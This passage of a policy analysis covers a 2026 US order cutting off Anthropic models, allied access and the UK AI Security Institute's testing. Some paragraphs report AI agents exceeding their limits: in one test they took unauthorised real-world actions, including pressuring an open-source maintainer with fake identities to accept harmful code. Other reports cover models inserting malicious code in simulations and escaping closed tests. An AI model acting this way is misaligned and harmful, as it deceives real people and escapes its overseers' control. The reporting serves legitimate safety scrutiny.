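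Later evidence suggests that the EU had an offer of access in June but did not yet have working access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That would be odd if the Commission had been using the model since early June. The Financial Times may have been referring to the offer, or to Fable 5, which any customer could use between 9 and 12 June.

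The order interrupted a negotiation that was close to success, rather than taking a working defensive tool away from the EU's institutions. ENISA then waited about three more months. By the time its testers started, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which they could not access.

The Commission's public response was restrained. It said it was assessing what the directive meant for EU citizens, and that the models were useful for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns. It had reason to be careful, because it still wanted access to Mythos and needed both Anthropic and Washington to agree.

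### Canada's response

During a visit to Ireland on 14 June, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said that "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The mistake, he said, would be to accept the situation and fail to diversify. He later compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and spoke of "model risk", the danger that many important systems fail together because they rely on the same model.

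The comparison fits software that needs a particular model to function. It fits the June episode less well, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept running. An order covering every American frontier model at once would be a closer parallel to 2008. No such order was issued, though the theory behind the letter was not specific to Anthropic. In the text published by Representative Liccardo's office, the four House members who questioned the letter's legal basis also asked Lutnick whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and who would decide when access could return.

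### The G7 summit at Evian

The leaders of the G7 met at Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline everywhere. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, had invited the heads of the main American AI companies and several smaller ones to a working lunch on the last day.

Macron was the most outspoken of the allied leaders. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). He also threatened that France would not buy these companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). He said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

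It is unclear how directly anyone raised this with Trump. Macron told reporters of a forceful plea to the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) quotes Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral and attended the lunch, as saying of the suspension that "it wasn't addressed head-on". The conversation had instead approached it through the interdependence of supply chains. RUSI also says that the leaders did not discuss the directive. The allies did not confront Trump together at the lunch, but Macron may have made the plea in another meeting, or in general terms that did not mention Anthropic.

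Allied governments mostly tried to secure access for themselves. European governments planned to avoid the feud with Anthropic and lobby for recognition as trusted partners of the United States, according to The National (2026). In *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Stargardter reports for Reuters that the leaders discussed a scheme under which such partners could use advanced American models to build up their cyber defences. They left open whether the partners would be countries or companies. The choice matters because an allied government could negotiate for all its citizens if Washington selects countries, whereas selecting companies would let Washington admit a French bank and refuse the French state's own cybersecurity agency.

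A forum for safety standards drew more agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international body to set testing standards, and Macron announced a platform where a group of democracies would define them, with ministers to meet in September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the United States would lead the process and that common standards could help secure "ongoing and continued access" to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

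Under the bargain Lehane offered, allies would adopt standards shaped largely in America and could expect steadier access in return. Mensch distrusted it, arguing that whoever owns and enforces the standards gains an unassailable position in other countries' markets. Mistral competes with the American companies, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but his warning fits what had just happened. Britain had tested Fable 5 alongside the Americans and gained no protection by doing so. A standards forum would protect allies better only if it came with an explicit promise of access, and nobody at Evian is reported to have made one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced no binding outcome.

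### Who got access back, and when

Trump's tone softened soon after the summit. By 19 June he was saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and hinting that the restrictions might ease, according to *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had sent a senior technical team to Washington the weekend after the order and was holding daily talks with the government.

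On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Semafor reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies, and Anthropic described them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Chatham House points out that all of them were American.

The exemption extended to foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, so Commerce was now restricting access by employer rather than by nationality. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but an engineer at the French government's cybersecurity agency could not.

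Lutnick said little about how an organisation qualified. His letter mentioned "diversion risks" and "appropriate safeguards", and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An allied hospital or bank had no published criteria to meet. Some American agencies may never have lost access. Officials and company executives told the Financial Times during the shutdown that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, though they did not say which ones.

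Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. People familiar with the administration had correctly predicted a general reversal rather than special treatment for any one country. There is little sign that allied pressure caused the reversal. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

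Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, alert them quickly to serious ways round those safeguards, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government testing. It made none of these promises to allied governments, expressing only a hope that the arrangement might become a template for international coordination.

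Allied access to Mythos 5 did not resume when the US Commerce Department ended its licence requirement. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On general sale worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Withdrawn from all customers | Withdrawn from all customers, by Anthropic's account |
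| 26 to 30 June | Still withdrawn | More than 100 listed American institutions |
| From 1 July | On general sale worldwide | American institutions, with foreign partners still waiting |
| September | On general sale worldwide | ENISA begins testing |

### The NATO summit in Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable 5's return. By then, access to Mythos was an issue for the alliance because the United States could decide which members' networks its best defensive tool would protect. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, told Politico before the meeting that AI was "fundamentally changing the threat landscape" and that NATO had to adapt. Popp argued that allies could use any capability open to their adversaries if they moved first.

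Two days before the summit, Stanciuc wrote that he expected governments to argue about access privately and the official business barely to mention it. Evian had gone much the same way. An ally that wants a favour from Washington has reason to ask quietly, and each government could hope to do better alone than in a group. But quiet requests produce no common allied position, and Washington can then answer them one at a time.

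The EU was also pursuing its own talks. On 1 July it had a delegation in the United States to settle the scope of a regular technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

### Measured effects and predictions

Few firm figures are available. The licence requirement lasted 18 days. Fable 5 was off the market for about 19 days, and the listed American institutions were without Mythos 5 for 14. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer, but Anthropic gave no date for restoring their access and did not say how many allied organisations had lost it. Anthropic referred to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so the figure is best read as its potential audience.

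Most other claims about the damage are forecasts. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the ban would hamper the search for software flaws, and DW later reported that more than 170 technology executives had signed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, said that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allies should have been using the models for defence at that moment. Her argument is sound, but the shutdown also kept the two models from attackers. The harm to allied defenders depends on how many flaws they would have found and repaired in those weeks, which nobody has measured.

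Predictions about trust are even harder to check. Macron expected customers to refuse American AI that Washington could turn off. RUSI expected some countries to rely more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and others to spend more on national AI programmes. Chatham House thought the policy's volatility would deter investors and obstruct international cooperation on safety.

The first few weeks gave these forecasts mixed support. The Commission was asking for more access to Mythos on 1 July, and the EU had joined Pax Silica the week before. Investors also seemed calm. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told DW that prediction-market odds of Anthropic announcing a stock-market listing before November were 85 percent and had barely moved in the week after the order. But customers who have no equal alternative will keep buying even from a supplier they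 distrust. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere said governments were concluding that they would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". If that is right, the loss of trust will show up over several years, in what allies build and the contracts they sign.

### A corrected mistake or a lasting power

One can read the episode as an error that the government corrected in 18 days. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding from the start. The capability in the Amazon report turned out to be common, Trump softened his position within a week, and the controls ended everywhere at once, so no ally had to pay for its own access. The administration was also new to this and under time pressure, and the formal review process in its executive order was not yet running. With a working process, it might have handled the Amazon report without a worldwide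 ban.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the government's own conduct. Commerce did not say it had made a mistake. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, presented the two weeks before the first exemptions as quick work that had protected both security and American leadership. Lutnick withdrew the requirement only after Anthropic made commitments, and he kept the power to impose it again. From the department's point of view, the letter had worked well, since within three weeks the department had obtained a better safeguard, closer cooperation and an earlier look at future models.

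Events at OpenAI also suggest that the government's power over access to models will last. On 26 June, the day of the first exemptions for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, reportedly at the government's request. There was no public shutdown this time, and allied customers lost no access because they had not yet received the model. Developers have good reason to agree to such requests after seeing a competitor lose its best product overnight.

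The second reading is therefore stronger, although the two are compatible. Officials may well have misjudged the Amazon report, but they still learned that with one letter they could cut every ally off from a frontier model within hours and get its developer to negotiate. They also saw that a sudden withdrawal angers allies, disrupts American customers and invites lawsuits. Delaying a release does little of this, so if Washington restricts access again, it will more probably withhold a model from foreigners at launch than withdraw one they already use. Allies would find that harder to contest, and might not know for some time what they were missing.

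## Government review before release, and whether allies may test too

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials a quieter way to influence who uses a new model. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models before other users get them, and to choose the early users together with officials. It describes both steps as voluntary.

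### How the order works

Part of Trump's order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns American networks. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the cyber defences of government systems and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directed agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

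The part on new models gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review process with these steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, to measure a model's cyber capabilities.
2. Officials set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, consults other officials and decides whether a model has reached it. A model that has is a "covered frontier model".
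3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 September and the government takes its full 30 days. Trusted partners could have the model on 1 October. The order does not limit how long their exclusive access may last, so a company in Paris that is not a partner might get the model two weeks later or the following year. An unsigned draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The cut to 30 lets partners get the model sooner but does not limit how much longer everyone else may have to wait.

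The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, an omission the think tank IAPS calls consequential. Because the tests are secret, an allied government cannot tell in advance whether a model it wants will be covered. Even developers are to see the assessments only "as appropriate".

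Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the process. The Commerce Department, home of CAISI, has only a consulting role. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI significant. The choice also affects allies unequally. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have worked closely with the NSA for decades, whereas most other allies know it less well. AISI's natural partner is CAISI rather than the NSA. The State Department is not among the agencies named.

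The order does not mention allies. It does not limit the term "trusted partner" to Americans, so a foreign government or hospital could in principle become one, but the order gives them no way to apply.

A short clause in the order disclaims any power to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause governs only how officials may read that section of the order, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Lutnick used such an authority ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue based on the disclaimer.

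### An unpublished framework

The agencies completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from 13 October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most to allies, and it was still open two days after the White House had reportedly let British testers back in. Allied officials had to ask the White House or a developer, and could not check the answer against the text.

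The Congressional Research Service says the process could fall short if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too brief to find the risks. Congress has provided no new money for it. The process would also bring sensitive details about models into federal computer systems, which would make those systems more attractive to spies.

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The government is therefore both a reviewer of these models and a customer for them. Up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable to an agency that defends networks or breaks into them, apart from any testing. An ally has some reason to wonder whether a delay that officials describe as testing also serves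 other purposes.

### Whether this is licensing

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order to The New York Times as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", in a statement quoted by IAPP. That description is legally accurate. A licensing system forbids an activity without permission and punishes violators, but the order contains no prohibition or penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already agreed to give the government's standards institute their major models before and after release, so early government testing was not new.

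Ropes & Gray warned in June that the voluntary arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", and by October Conner was calling the result a de facto licensing system. The limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 supports this criticism. OpenAI gave the model to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, reportedly at the government's request. The benchmark and the framework were not due for another five weeks, so officials chose the partners with no published threshold and perhaps no finished one.

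OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. A staged release lowers the risk of an embarrassing misuse, and Anthropic had restricted its Mythos preview in April without being ordered to. But OpenAI also knew from Anthropic's case that officials could follow a request with a binding letter the same afternoon.

A developer that refused a request and suffered for it would be better evidence of coercion. Anthropic may be one, but the only source for the claim that it refused a request to pause Fable 5's launch is one anonymous official. If the claim is correct, other developers had good reason to treat later requests as instructions.

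The administration also ordered CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models. One argument for the order is that a detailed evaluation can show an attacker which model to use and for what. But published evaluations were the part of American government testing that every ally could read. Without them, an ally learns the results only if an American official chooses to share them, and outsiders find it harder to tell whether the government is delaying a model for a technical reason or a political one.

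"Licensing in all but name" fairly describes the position of the few American companies that make the most capable models, because they could plausibly lose their best product if they refused a request. It fits smaller developers less well, because their models are unlikely to reach the threshold. For allies, the informal system is in one respect worse than a licence. Export law sets a target date for decisions and requires reasons for a refusal, whereas an informal request involves no application that an ally could support and no decision that the developer could appeal. However, officials can drop a request as easily as they make one, as they did in October.

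### British testers lose early access

AISI was used to getting American models before the public did. According to The Next Web, it tested the Mythos preview in April, and the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June AISI helped test the safeguards on Fable 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI was also allowed to test Mythos 5 when only selected American organisations could otherwise use it.

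On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, so the omission looked at first like Anthropic's own decision.

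Politico changed that impression on 24 September, when it reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched those models on 22 September, the day Trump met Andy Burnham, by then the British prime minister, at the United Nations.

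The request may not be why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House prompted the company to do so, but Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Officials could have approached Anthropic privately weeks before anyone reported it. AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra in the same week does not necessarily contradict this explanation, since American testers may have finished with Astra sooner. Anthropic may also have had its own reason, because its agents had misbehaved during an AISI test in July and it had paused some outside cyber evaluations as a result. The company did not publicly explain the decision at the time.

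A senior American official told Politico that the reason for the request was that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before partners received them. The official added that this was "because they're American companies" and had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The sequence matches the executive order, which puts the government ahead of "other trusted partners". It also makes some sense for a model that finds unknown flaws, since each extra user could be the source of a leak before American networks are repaired.

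The same reasoning fits Mythos 5.1 poorly, because American organisations outside the government were already using that model and its official review was presumably over. The remaining motive was to secure American systems first. Testers can finish a review in 30 days, but securing systems has no clear end point because a government can always find another network that needs work.

In comments collected by The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, said that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of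 online speech, though no official is reported to have given that reason.

British officials privately feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist, but their public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with partners including Anthropic, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". AISI needs developers' permission to test models, so it could have lost more access by quarrelling with them in public. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that the institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain, but it would do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

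The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. Butcher credits the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again. If Google DeepMind belongs on that list, the restriction had covered a company headquartered in London.

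| Model | What AISI could do |
|---|---|
| Mythos preview | Published test results in April |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, and tested Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | No testing before release on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release in early September |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | White House asked the developers to withhold them until US review was done |
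| GPT-6.2 Astra | Published test results on 1 December |

The reversal allows developers to share models with AISI but does not require them to. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about the reversal, so Britain regained its access without any published promise that it would last.

Britain still did better in October than in June, when it asked for an exemption from the licence requirement and got nothing. The exemption would have given a whole country's users a model that Washington considered dangerous. In the autumn Britain wanted access only for a small government laboratory that already had working relationships with the developers. Washington gives up much less by agreeing to the second request, and it gets the test results.

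### What the institute could not do

Anthropic described the earlier arrangement in September 2025. As Ticong summarises it, government researchers received internal security information and models at several stages of development, including versions that no customer could use. They attacked early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

Much of the value of testing before release comes from its timing. If a tester finds a way around a safeguard two weeks before launch, the developer can retrain the safeguard before any customer uses the model. After launch, someone else may already have found the same weakness, and the developer has to repair a product in use or withdraw it. The Amazon report on Fable 5 came after launch.

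AISI could still test publicly available models as a customer, with the safeguards on. Such tests show what an ordinary user can do, but the safeguards can hide what the model is capable of without them. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale, so AISI could not test it even in this way. Fable 5.1, which is public, uses the same underlying model and could have given the testers some clues, but it blocks the sensitive work they would most want to measure. For at least those weeks, British officials had to rely on Anthropic or Americans for an account of what Mythos 5.1 could do.

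The White House request interrupted AISI's supply of new models, but AISI continued to work on those it already had. On 29 September, during the dispute, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported AISI's findings on the OpenAI model that AISI had received earlier that month. In simulated open-source projects, where volunteers maintain software that others build into their products, the model created fake identities and inserted malicious code.

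### The December results

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. AISI's testers had built the network, called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a much weaker network.

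AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer would get less help with an attack than the testers did. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. A well-staffed company might therefore have stopped them. Still, a model that gets into a hardened network every time is a serious problem for the many organisations that lack such staff.

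Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Testing lets a dependent ally's government warn its hospitals and companies using evidence its own staff produced, even about a model those organisations cannot use.

OpenAI had evidently given AISI more than a customer's access, because customers cannot turn the safeguards off. It is unclear from the publication date whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. AISI did not include Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's latest restricted model, in the exercise. It wrote that it expects to test other developers' models in future, which suggests that it had not yet tested Anthropic's models on Zero Energy, but it may have received Mythos 5.2 for other tests.

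These results do not show whether allied banks, utilities or security agencies could use either model, or how long they waited for access after American ones got it. Both would depend on the developers' terms and any conditions in the unpublished framework.

### What outside testers add, and what they risk

Developers have an interest in favourable results. CAISI is more independent, but it belongs to the department that imposed the June controls, and officials there could be pressed to find a model either safe or dangerous. A British laboratory is under different pressures. In June, other allies would have benefited from a published assessment, made outside the American government, of how serious the Amazon finding was. Now that CAISI may not publish, AISI's reports are also among the few government evaluations that other allies can read.

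AISI is not fully independent, because it needs the developers' consent and has reason not to offend them. But it has published unwelcome findings about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", also said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, leaving AISI out removes more than half of the two institutes' combined ability to find problems before launch.

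An accident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the risks of testing. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI found that some of the AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations. It had run the same challenge 122 times across several models. According to Ticong, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent used made-up identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

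AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and it had not explicitly told them what not to do online. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that AISI also disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the NCSC the same day. Testers who remove a model's safeguards need very good containment, even if they can respond quickly.

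Limiting such tests to American testers would not remove this danger. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

The risk of outsiders stealing a model depends on what the tester holds. A foreign institute that kept a copy of the weights would be a tempting target, because no one can recall a stolen copy. If the institute instead sends requests to the developer's servers, an intruder could steal a login to a version without safeguards, or notes on how to defeat the public version's safeguards. Either theft would be harmful, but the developer can cancel a login and repair a safeguard. Remote testing is therefore much safer for the developer, although some research needs the weights.

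Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, a foreign laboratory that never holds the weights adds little to the risk that already exists at the developer. This argument weakens as the number of testers grows. If each laboratory independently had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the yearly chance of at least one serious leak would be 2 percent with one laboratory and about 18 percent with ten. The real figures are unknown, and one badly secured tester could add more risk than several good ones, but the calculation supports having a few well-protected laboratories share their findings rather than running separate tests in every allied capital.

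### A discovery from unreleased models

In early December, the problem for allies shifted from how to test a model to whether anyone would tell them what a model had found. Banks, governments and software companies protect data with cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems thought to be too hard to solve in practice. A weakness in the mathematics affects users of that method in every country. Owners of affected systems have to switch to another method, which can take years, because they can't fix the weakness by repairing a line of code.

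On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses of this kind in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

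The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the administration and the two developers then coordinated their statements, after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. By then the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

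Washington also briefed Britain's NCSC. It is unclear which other allies it told, or whether any of them knew before the NSA's public announcement on 2 December. The companies say they informed the US government and mention no one else. The other Five Eyes countries are the most likely to have heard early, because their signals-intelligence agencies work closely together. Germany, Japan and the EU's institutions use much of the same cryptography and had as much need to know. The companies made their discoveries "in recent months", so a government that heard promptly could have started listing its vulnerable systems well before one that learned from the news.

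There were good reasons for secrecy here. A skilled attacker who learned even the name of a weak algorithm would know where to look, and briefing more governments would have made a leak more likely. But the NSA's job is both to protect American systems and to read foreign messages, and a period when few others know of a weakness helps with the first and could help with the second. Allies that were not told cannot check whether the NSA used these findings against them, though there is no evidence that it did.

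Better access for AISI might not have helped. The executive order provides for review of covered models that a developer plans to release, but these weaknesses emerged during the companies' own tests of unreleased models. A foreign tester might examine the same model without running the same experiment, and so never learn of the result. Allies would need a separate American promise to notify them of dangerous discoveries. The order creates a clearinghouse for American agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate on software flaws, but it does not provide for allied governments to take part.

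## Shared rules and shared testing among allies

Allied governments already belonged to several groups that share information about AI risks when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. None of these groups clearly obliged the two companies or the US government to tell the allies, and most rely on goodwill. The EU's AI Act has penalties, but it applies to models on the European market, and the findings came from unreleased models.

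| Channel | Who takes part | What it produces | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7, a wider group of supporting countries, and companies that choose to report | A code of conduct and published company reports | Bad publicity at most |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Treaty duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Questions from other parties, but no fines |
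| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary pledges | Bad publicity at most |
| Network of testing institutes | At its launch, government testers from nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and advice on methods | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | Legal duties, information requests and official evaluations | Fines, or removal of the model from the EU market |

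### Declarations, company reports and a treaty

Japan started the Hiroshima Process in 2023, while it chaired the G7. That October the G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Schwab and colleagues describe the process as the first multilateral effort to single out systems by their capability. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and protect the weights from theft.

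The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies, handles the reporting. In 2025 it began publishing companies' answers to a standard questionnaire on how they look for risks, test models and deal with incidents. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official in Ottawa can use the answers to compare how two companies say they test for cyber risks. But the OECD does not check the answers against the models, and a developer can leave out unfavourable results.

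The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, chose a treaty instead. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council members. Parties must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party can apply the convention's obligations to private companies or take other suitable measures. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and this exemption would probably cover anything like Lutnick's letter. The Biden administration signed the convention, but a signature does not oblige the United States to ratify it.

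The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, and Vice President JD Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries signed, including the United States and China, but the declaration was voluntary and committed them to little. The hosts had also changed the summits' theme, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" at Paris and "impact" at New Delhi.

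Schwab and colleagues cite a more hopeful view, "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments, similar standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul have gone a step further, since the EU's Code of Practice now calls for similar documents. But the process depends on companies and governments continuing to take part, and it gives allies no way to bring back a company or government that stops.

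### The network of testing institutes

Testing institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU held the first meeting of their network in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States was the network's first chair. The members wanted to rely on one another's results so that each would not have to repeat every test. This only works if two laboratories that test the same model get roughly the same answer.

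American, British and Singaporean testers ran common tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in how a laboratory set up a test could change the score.

A second exercise, in 2025, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers and found that its reliability, compared with human reviewers, varied too. A regulator in Nairobi therefore has good reason not to rely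 on a test run only in English.

The third exercise covered agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. Both groups concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the members did not need the US government's consent. They gained useful practice but did not have to decide who may test a restricted American model or see the results.

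In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", as the American institute had done that June when it became CAISI. Britain took over as coordinator. The United States is still a member, and CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, but that was a project between two institutes on a Chinese model, so no American company's secrets were at stake. The network has no treaty and no duty to share models, so the British had no network rule to invoke when the White House had developers keep new models from AISI in September.

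### What the AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, wherever the developers are headquartered. Each developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

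The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Act presumes a model is this capable once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights.

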